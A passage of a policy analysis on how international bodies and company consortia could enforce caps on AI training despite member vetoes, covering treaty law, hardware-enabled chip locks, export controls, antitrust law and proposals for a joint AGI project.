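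This power is best suited to sudden discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If someone found a similar improvement, the director-general could lower the limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.4 × 10²³ the same day. A month later, either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. It is unclear whether the director-general could then declare the same emergency again.

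A government could also obstruct earlier, by blocking appointments, as happened at the WTO. The council appoints the director-general by consensus for four years, so either government could keep the post empty, and Article III does not provide for a deputy. Dismissal also requires consensus, which gives some protection to a director-general who has angered only one government.

The draft also lets the technical body order a pause in training if it sees worrying capabilities in a model. If the body cannot verify what a data centre's chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, so A would gain nothing by covering the cameras. But either government could probably use its veto over the technical body to cancel an order against its own data centres. The emergency power seems safer from a veto, because the draft states that the change stays in force for 30 days.

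### Chips that need fresh signatures

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that would enforce an agreement themselves. Each AI chip would have a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant casing, to check computations against a set of rules. The processor might, for instance, block the training of a model above a cap unless the model had passed certain safety tests. It would accept new rules only with digital signatures from a group of approving states. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would then lock.

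If a grant expires every quarter unless members vote unanimously to renew it, A can no longer use its veto to protect itself, and B can stop the training run by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires all approving states to sign new rules but lets a majority extend old ones, since B could again refuse for bad reasons. If A signs and each of the other four states has the earlier 5 per cent chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, an extension that needs all five signatures fails almost one time in five. An extension that needs only three fails about once in 2,000 times.

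However, the rules expire for everyone, so B would lock its own chips as well as A's. To stop A alone, the body would need a separate licence for A's chips. The effect of that licence depends on the number of signatures.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Who can stop A's chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|
| 5 | Any one of the other four |
| 4 | Any two of the other four |
| 3 | Any three of the other four |
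| 2 | Only the other four together |
| 1 | Nobody, because A can sign for itself |

With three signatures, B, C and D can stop A even if E helps it. More generally, if a licence needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it has more than n − k votes.

Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a blocking share of the votes on new rules. If a major power lacked one, other states could adopt rules that slow down the type of chip it mainly uses or force it to share its technology. But if every major power has a veto, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict new rules can be.

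Worse, one state could secretly break the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign the update that would repair the fault, or let everyone else's chips expire while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states. They suggest random tests of finished chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would detect a batch of 1,000 doctored chips about 63 per cent of the time, so the body would need other safeguards too.

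When its licence expires, a chip could fall back on stricter basic rules that still allowed small computations and approved models, so a hospital could keep using its software while A's training stopped. Aarne and Petrie consider this too difficult for early versions. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought chip controls able to withstand covert attacks by capable states would take another two to five years to develop.

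### False alarms and outdated caps

A vote is slow, but it gives members a chance to notice a mistake. Suppose monitors check 100 permitted training runs a year, wrongly raise the alarm on 1 per cent of them, and catch nine out of ten real breaches. If a real breach happens once in ten years, the body receives about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every eleven years, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Automatic expulsion would be reckless at that rate, but a two-week pause while inspectors investigate would be bearable.

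In the repeated game used earlier, whether an automatic punishment or a vote deters better depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose that monitors catch 90 per cent of breaches and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the rounds in which A keeps the cap. If permanent punishment follows every alarm, A keeps the cap when its discount factor is at least 0.56. The threshold rises to 0.63 if the other four members must all agree first and each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting punishment when A is guilty and a 20 per cent chance when it is innocent. The automatic rule deters better than the vote unless the false-alarm rate exceeds about 15 per cent.

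A trigger based on a fixed cap on computing power can also work as designed and still give no protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years, a training run just below the cap could produce a model that would have required nine times as much computing power when the cap was set.

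Since A could veto a lower cap, the founders could write a treaty under which the cap falls by a factor of three every year unless all members agree otherwise. But if the computing power needed fell only by half each year, the cap would be about 3.4 times too strict after three years, and a single member could block a correction. A panel of experts could reduce errors in both directions by setting the yearly rate within limits fixed in the treaty.

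A may also deny that it reached the cap. If it trained a model in three stages, each just below the limit, it would claim three legal runs, while B would count one illegal run. The definition of a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft does not expressly cover this case. Under a treaty, all the training that goes into one model could be counted together. The pause could also begin on the meter reading and the dispute be resolved afterwards, so that A would no longer gain from prolonging it.

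### Why members would agree in advance

A government may accept such rules when a body is founded because it could later want to bring a complaint itself. The United States, now the main obstacle to the WTO's appeal system, has filed 124 complaints there, compared with the European Union's 114, according to Mail & Guardian. Iran accepted snapback in return for sanctions relief, and Russia and China accepted it for a limited period. An AI treaty could offer similar terms, such as access to chips and a review after a fixed number of years.

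Agreement also depends on how dangerous governments think an AI race is. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers that value winning the race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance. If cheating first gives a power at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race could be enough for both to join and comply. A government that saw almost no risk, or expected to win easily, would have little reason to sign.

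Aarne and Petrie also think that an agreement may be more stable if the parties check one another's chips than if the chips enforce the rules. If the chips enforce the rules and one party cheats, the others might have to unlock their own chips before they could respond, which would give the cheater a longer lead. With checks alone, they could respond at once. This is an argument for using automatic enforcement sparingly, perhaps only for a pause at the cap.

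### A trigger at the cap

Suppose the five members adopt such a pause. Every large data centre has a meter that counts operations, and a run that reaches the cap stops for 30 days. Inspectors have 14 days to report. If they confirm a breach, the chips stay off until A deletes the model. If they find an error or miss the deadline, A can start again. If A refuses to let them in, the pause continues. Only a unanimous vote of the five members can end the pause sooner.

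A's run reaches the cap and stops. A objects, but B wants the pause to continue, so A's objection has no effect. E's opinion has no effect either, and E may prefer that, since A cannot blame E for a decision E never made. Besides punishing A, the pause removes most of the gain from breaking the cap if it stops the run before A has a better model. A much weaker threat is then enough to deter A.

A still has several ways to resist. It can block inspections by refusing to approve new inspectors, unless the old ones stay in office until they are replaced. It can disconnect the meter, so the treaty should treat a missing reading as a reading above the cap. It can train on undeclared chips, which doesn't trigger the pause, so another member has to request an inspection. Or it can openly switch the chips back on. Unless the chips lock themselves, the other members then need a measure that works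 outside A's data centres. If that measure involves trade, E again has to choose between the body and its chip supplier.

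## Acting without the member that blocks

If A switches its chips back on, B, C and D can still respond without a decision by the body. Each government keeps control of its own export laws and markets, and general international law limits how it may use them against a state that has broken a treaty.

### What the law of treaties allows

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a "material breach" as repudiating a treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A training run far above the cap would almost certainly qualify, but a late report probably would not. For treaties with more than two parties, the article gives different rights to different groups.

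| Who may act | What they may do | In the five-member body |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, towards the offender alone or for everyone | B, C, D and E must all agree |
| A party specially affected by the breach | Suspend the treaty between itself and the offender | B can act alone if it can show special harm |
| Any other party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend the treaty for itself | B can act alone and stop keeping the cap |

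If the founders write no rule of their own, E can therefore block a joint response, even though A has no say. B would also struggle to show special harm, because an oversized training run endangers everyone about equally. B would have a better case if A had used the new model to break into B's networks.

The right in the last row fits an AI cap best. Lawyers usually illustrate it with disarmament treaties, in which each state gives up weapons only because the others do. But using the right releases B from the cap, so B could lawfully respond to one dangerous training run by starting another.

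The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a state must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. In that time, 10,000 AI chips could complete almost 40 training runs of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the two draft AI treaties. The wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency. Founders can also replace the procedure entirely, because a treaty's own provisions on breaches take precedence over Article 60.

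B can also take countermeasures, temporarily breaking one of its own obligations to A to make A comply. It might, for example, stop deliveries of chip-making machines that a trade treaty requires it to allow. The UN's International Law Commission set out the limits in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often cite although they are not a treaty. B must first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasures must target only A, be proportionate to the injury and be reversible as far as possible, and B must end them once A complies. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. If A turns out to be innocent, B will itself have broken the law.

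Many unfriendly acts, such as ending voluntary cooperation on research, need no such justification because no treaty forbids them.

### Export controls outside the common list

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control. Russia is a member, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many proposed additions failed. In 2024 Britain, France, Canada, Japan, the United States and several others adopted largely matching national controls on items such as quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. The United States also waived individual licences for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls.

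These governments could act quickly because they had kept the power to decide. Wassenaar members write the lists together, but each issues licences under its own law. By acting separately, they mainly lost uniformity. A buyer can exploit the differences between national lists or buy from a member that has not adopted the new controls.

In the five-member body, B, C and D could restrict what they sell to A in the same way. The effect would depend less on their computing power than on what A cannot buy elsewhere. If C makes the only machines that can print A's most advanced chips, C, with 10 per cent of the computing power, has more influence than B, with 35 per cent. A might order the machines through E, so the controls would have to cover resale, and E would again have to choose a side. The controls would also come too late to affect a training run already in progress.

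Governments can also restrict what A sells. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in November 2026 that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call on AI safety to gain access to markets. The call is voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. B, C and D could provide enforcement by closing their own markets to models trained above the cap. This would hurt a company that depends on foreign customers, but it would matter much less to a government that wants the model for its army.

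### Another legal basis in the same organisation

Members can sometimes avoid a veto by using a different clause in an existing treaty. EU sanctions require unanimity and normally expire unless all 27 governments renew them. The sanctions that froze about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets came up for renewal every six months, so Hungary could have released the assets by refusing once. In December 2025 the Council instead used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority. Over the opposing votes of Hungary and Slovakia, it banned the transfer of the assets back to Russia without a six-month deadline.

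Article 122 was not written for foreign policy, so the governments had to argue that returning the money would seriously harm the EU's economy. Hungary called the move unlawful. The majority also could not easily go further, because Belgium, where most of the assets are held, resisted a plan to use them for a loan to Ukraine. A week later, the EU's leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion instead. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not block this, on condition that they would not have to pay for it.

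An AI treaty might similarly require unanimity for penalties but allow a majority to change technical rules. B, C and D could then tighten the monitoring of all large data centres, including A's, without calling it a penalty. But A might foresee this at the founding and insist on a veto over technical rules as well. Founders who want to keep this option should state plainly what the majority may do, so that they don't have to rely on a strained reading of a clause in an emergency.

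### A treaty among the willing

Governments that cannot change a treaty may negotiate a separate one. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decide by consensus, agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty about 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

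The treaty achieved a good deal without them. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has nearly ended. But Russia, which stayed outside the treaty, went on to use mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had kept to the ban for years while a Russian attack seemed remote, but they left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they had come to fear one.

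An AI treaty among B, C and D would probably come under this pressure much sooner, because a country that gives up the largest training runs may fall behind in many fields at once, while an army that gives up mines can use other weapons. The treaty also would not protect its members if A lost control of a model, since the damage may reach B even if B has kept to its cap.

### Moving to a forum that votes

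Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have tried to get around the consensus rule in Geneva by going to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that led to consultations in New York the following May. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it but could not stop it. The Geneva talks still remained the main forum, and the consultations produced no treaty.

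The UN General Assembly can adopt the text of a treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in 2014.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took the same path in 1996, after India had blocked it in Geneva, and is still not in force. Its supporters got around India's veto over the text, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. B, C and D would make the same mistake if their new AI treaty took effect only once A ratified it. Without that condition, the treaty could take effect at once, though A would still have no duty to obey it.

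Any UN member can propose a resolution on AI at any time, as the United States and China have done. But *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports doubts that the UN could do much beyond hosting discussions unless Washington were persuaded to support it. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. A vote can show A how isolated it is but cannot make A shut down its computers.

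### Protective actions in the 2025 draft

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides a forceful way to act without the council, but the process begins with an ordinary complaints procedure. Under Article XI, any party can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the accuser can ask the executive council to examine the case. A council that finds a violation can require more monitoring, order the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". A finding needs consensus, so the United States and China can each block it and the measures that would follow.

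Article XII lets any single party take protective actions without a finding if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. With such evidence, the United States could bomb a Chinese data centre without anyone's consent, even though the council needs consensus to reprimand China.

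The draft requires an action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement that identifies the target and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

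The council reviews each action only afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation. But if this finding also needs consensus, as other findings of a violation do, the United States and China could each veto a ruling against their own strikes, while smaller parties could not veto rulings against theirs.

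Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves in any case, and that a clear warning deters better than an unspoken one. The legal basis for using force is shaky. Countermeasures may not involve force, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. States disagree about whether they may strike first even when an attack is imminent, and a training run is not an attack in the ordinary sense. A party could perhaps be said to have accepted the risk of a strike by signing, but a country outside the agreement has not. If the target has nuclear weapons, a promise by other states not to retaliate would also give the attacker little protection.

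Letting every member act alone creates the opposite problem from unanimity, because one member's mistake is then enough to start an attack. Suppose A's training run is harmless, but each of the other four members independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attempt at superintelligence. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 19 per cent. If two members had to agree before anyone used force, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall to 1.4 per cent. If the danger were real and each member had an 80 per cent chance of recognising it, at least two would do so 97 per cent of the time. Real judgements are not independent, since allies share intelligence and may share its errors, but requiring a second member's agreement seems well worth the small delay. Trade restrictions are easier to reverse than force, so a single member could reasonably impose them alone.

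### Leaving an AI agreement

A blocking member can respond to outside pressure by withdrawing from the treaty. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention normally allows a party to leave only with the consent of all the others, so any one of them can block its exit. The exceptions are when the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

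Arms treaties more often let a state leave when "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how states have used such clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many governments still do not recognise that withdrawal.

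Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement that lets members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The exit clause is mainly meant for the case where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could leave before the outsider overtook them. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

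Scher and colleagues worry more about the member that leaves. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to supervisors or permanently disable them. After leaving, it remains exposed to protective actions. But a government that withdraws to train a larger model has little reason to surrender the chips it needs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention that members could install switches in one another's data centres or keep important equipment in third countries, but their draft requires neither.

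A short notice period therefore helps B respond to an outsider but gives it less time to prepare for A's departure. The founders could require 12 months' notice but allow four when independent experts confirm that an outsider is catching up. A could still break the rule, but it would do so openly and give the others clearer grounds for countermeasures.

Finke's five-year limit would also let A get rid of the cap on training by refusing everything and waiting. During the five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and the parties would have to agree on them. If they did not, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead if agreement among all of them seemed too unlikely. Keeping the old cap in force until the parties agreed on new conditions would also remove A's incentive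 to stall, although it might make A less willing to sign.

### The September 2026 call for an international institution

Some governments have begun to organise before the leading AI powers are ready to join. On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint declaration signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

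*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release models and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It does not propose a decision rule, define the thresholds, mention penalties or explain what the states should do once they convene.

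Stubb's comments suggest one possible rule, which is to let a majority find a state in breach. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* reports that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea because of its link to the UN. The IAEA's 35-member board can find a state in breach by majority vote, as it did with Iran in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The strongest step it can then take is to report the state to the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. Støre also hopes that the G7 and G20 will take up the issue, but those groups work by consensus.

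A commentary in IPS Journal recommends that the new institution have an independent technical body, like the one that serves the OECD's convention against bribery. The OECD body assesses each country, and the members approve the assessment by consensus minus one. This procedure would suit factual reports on AI safety fairly well, although an ally of the country under review could still block them.

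### Half of the computing power

B, C and D together have 50 per cent of the five members' computing power. If they leave the inactive body and found a new one with its own cap and majority voting, they can act together, but A and E, which have the other half, will be under no restraint.

Whether they gain depends on how badly A was behaving. Let x be the share of A's computing power that still follows the old rules, and suppose the other four comply fully. The old body then restrains 55 + 45x per cent of the total. The new body restrains 50 per cent, plus another 50 if pressure eventually brings in both A and E. If the probability of that is p, the new body restrains more on average when

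p > 0.1 + 0.9x.

If A ignores the cap completely, a chance of just over 10 per cent justifies the split. If A still follows the rules with half of its computing power, the chance has to exceed 55 per cent, rising to 91 per cent if it does so with nine-tenths. One forbidden training run may therefore be a poor reason to leave a body in which A otherwise reports its work and admits inspectors.

The comparison changes if other members follow A. After a year or two, B may decide that it is foolish to keep a cap that A ignores. If B gives up too, the old body restrains only the 20 per cent of chips held by C, D and E, plus whatever A still chooses to restrain. The harm from an inactive body can therefore grow well after the first breach. But all these figures treat every chip as equally dangerous. If the danger comes from the single most advanced model and A is training it, neither body provides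 much protection until somebody stops that training run.

A split can also become a lasting rivalry. The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization include China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), while most signatories of the September declaration are in Europe. Kazakhstan's president signed the declaration and his country also joined the Chinese-led organisation, so the groups do not exclude each other. But if A founded its own body with a looser cap, it could offer chips to any country that switched, and D might be tempted.

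B, C and D can stay in the old body, keep its cap and inspections in force, and add a separate agreement on export controls, market access and shared intelligence. A would still owe the same duties, and E would not have to vote against its supplier. A might leave in protest, but it would then give up its veto over the old body. This arrangement seems better than a complete split unless A uses the old body to obtain secrets or delay the others' response. The separate agreement should let A and E join as soon as inspectors confirm that they meet its conditions. If every member had to approve each newcomer, D could keep A out for reasons unrelated to safety.

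## Company consortia and joint AI projects

Governments that respond to a breach outside a blocked body usually have no court that can make A comply, but companies do. If A to E are companies that form a consortium by contract under English or New York law, A can veto every decision inside the consortium and still lose a lawsuit over its breach. Maggi and Morelli's case for unanimity is much weaker for companies because it assumes that no outside authority can enforce a decision.

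Enforcement depends heavily on who has the right to sue. Suppose the five companies own a joint company, and A has promised only that company to keep the cap. The joint company's board has to approve any lawsuit, and if approval must be unanimous, A's director can block it. The founders can prevent this by having each member make its promises directly to the other four. B could then sue alone, and E would not have to take sides against its supplier.

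Companies from different countries often choose arbitration, in which private judges settle the dispute. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions, so the winner could collect from the loser's assets in most of the world. A full case often takes more than a year. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator should issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file, but a training run on 10,000 chips can reach the limit in the draft AI treaties in just over two days, so the contract would still need an automatic pause to stop it.

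### What a contract can take from a member

Damages normally compensate the claimant for its loss. If company A breaches the agreement with a training run that ends without an accident, company B may be unable to prove much loss. In a consortium of five, if the breach is worth 10 units to A and each of the other four members can prove a loss of 2, A pays 8 in damages and still gains 2. The people most at risk from a dangerous model are usually not parties to the contract and cannot sue under it.

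The members can instead fix the sum in advance, within limits. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is unreasonable compared with the expected or actual harm. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. The same limits can apply to a forfeited deposit, so a court might refuse to enforce the forfeiture of a deposit large enough to deter A.

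A member that breaks the rules may also have to sell its shares. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a businessman had sold part of an advertising group and then broken his promise not to compete with it. The UK Supreme Court upheld terms that cancelled his remaining payments and made him sell the rest of his shares at a reduced price. Suppose A owns 45 per cent of a joint company worth 100 units, and the others may buy its shares at 30 per cent below their value after a breach. A would lose 13.5 units. If A would gain 10 units from the breach, the clause deters A only if A has at least a 74 per cent chance of losing the case.

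Losing a licence takes effect faster, especially if the member uses a model over the internet and has no copy of its own. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, describes such a benefit in Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic gives members exclusive access to a model that finds security flaws. The threat of losing access would mean little to A if it had an equally good model. If A already had a copy of the consortium's model, the other members could sue A for continuing to use it but could not be sure that A had deleted every copy.

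Expelling company A is less risky than expelling a member of a treaty body, because the contract can keep A's duties on secrecy and inspections in force after A leaves. However, a contract among companies does not bind A's government, which could order A to continue a training run for military reasons or forbid it to show evidence to arbitrators.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the best-known consortium of AI developers, has no public procedure for punishing a member. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders opened membership to companies that develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. They also promised a charter and an executive board.

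The Forum's public materials do not appear to include a voting rule or a procedure for suspending or removing a member. Its bylaws may well contain both, but American non-profit associations do not have to publish their bylaws. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member could veto its own removal.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company excluded from this exchange might learn later than its rivals about a new way to misuse its models. But excluding it could leave its customers less safe, and the other members would no longer hear about the flaws it found.

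### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

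The auditor reports to that committee. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. The four commitments do not limit the size of a training run or require a company to tell the other signatories what its auditor found.

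Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will meet to "establish standards and best practices", and it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law. No decision rule for these meetings is public. Whatever the rule is, a company can probably ignore a proposed standard it dislikes, because it has no legal duty to comply.

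The commitments became a little more specific on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. These deadlines make a missed commitment easier to see but carry no penalty.

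The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, could still act against a company that deceives the public. If a company advertised that an independent auditor checked its models when none did, the FTC could bring a case without asking the other five signatories. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, Baker Botts reports. But deception cases depend on what a company tells the public, so a company that says little is less exposed to them.

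### When slowing down together breaks the law

Unlike a promise to hire an auditor, a shared cap on training limits how fast each company can develop AI. Agreements between competitors to produce less are highly suspect under US law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could judge a cap in two ways under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. If a court considers the cap a bare agreement to restrict output, it is illegal whatever its purpose. If the cap is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits for competition against its harms.

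An engineers' association banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the ban in 1978 and would not accept the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that they had limited a specific danger rather than competition in general.

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, a step each company can take alone. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and possibly on limits to computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

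Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They accept that any one company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs infer an agreement largely from the rivals' public support for Amodei on the day he published his essay. This evidence may not be enough, because courts usually require more than similar conduct to prove an agreement.

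The court has not decided whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Companies and lawyers disagreed about whether an antitrust exemption was necessary. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Ferguson said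 everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations, since the two together could protect them from new rivals. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection.

Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes specialists with opposing views. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and that existing law protects them. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down. He suggests they could have agreed on safety procedures and let slower releases follow from those. This would help only if the procedures were genuine, since a court can consider what an agreement does as well as what it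 is called.

Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which US authorities accepted properly designed exchanges of technical data on cyberattacks. That statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their release dates or training investment. The authorities could publish new guidance, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the courts. Companies that want certainty about a shared cap would therefore need Congress to pass an exemption or impose the cap itself.

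Antitrust law removes much of the advantage that companies seemed to have over governments. If one company sues another for exceeding an agreed cap, the defendant can reply that the cap illegally restricted competition. A US court will not order a company to do what antitrust law forbids, and EU law voids prohibited agreements between competitors. A penalty for training too fast could even help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Contractual remedies are safer for promises such as admitting auditors, protecting model files or reporting incidents.

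Expelling a member can also break the law. In 1945 the US Supreme Court struck down Associated Press rules that helped member newspapers keep out local competitors. In 1985 it considered a purchasing cooperative that had expelled an office-supplies retailer without a hearing. The court held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that members need to compete. An AI consortium could well meet the second condition if membership came with scarce chips or the only access to a leading model. The expelled company would have a weaker complaint if the consortium had published its rules, applied them equally and let independent experts decide whether the company had broken them.

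### Intelsat for AGI

Governments and companies could also build advanced AI together instead of policing separate projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would prohibit frontier training outside the project. Forethought describes the plan as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

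One proposal models a joint AI project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on investment, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other eight founders together. Other countries and companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

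Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. But setting the AI's basic goals, releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deploying the system would each require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The United States would have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four could block a decision. The United States could also block these decisions alone, because everyone else together would have at most 48 per cent of the votes.

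Forethought avoids unanimity to make decisions faster and to persuade the United States to join, but this leaves other members with weak protection against the largest one. If a simple majority decided penalties, the United States could penalize Canada without any other member's support and block any penalty against itself.

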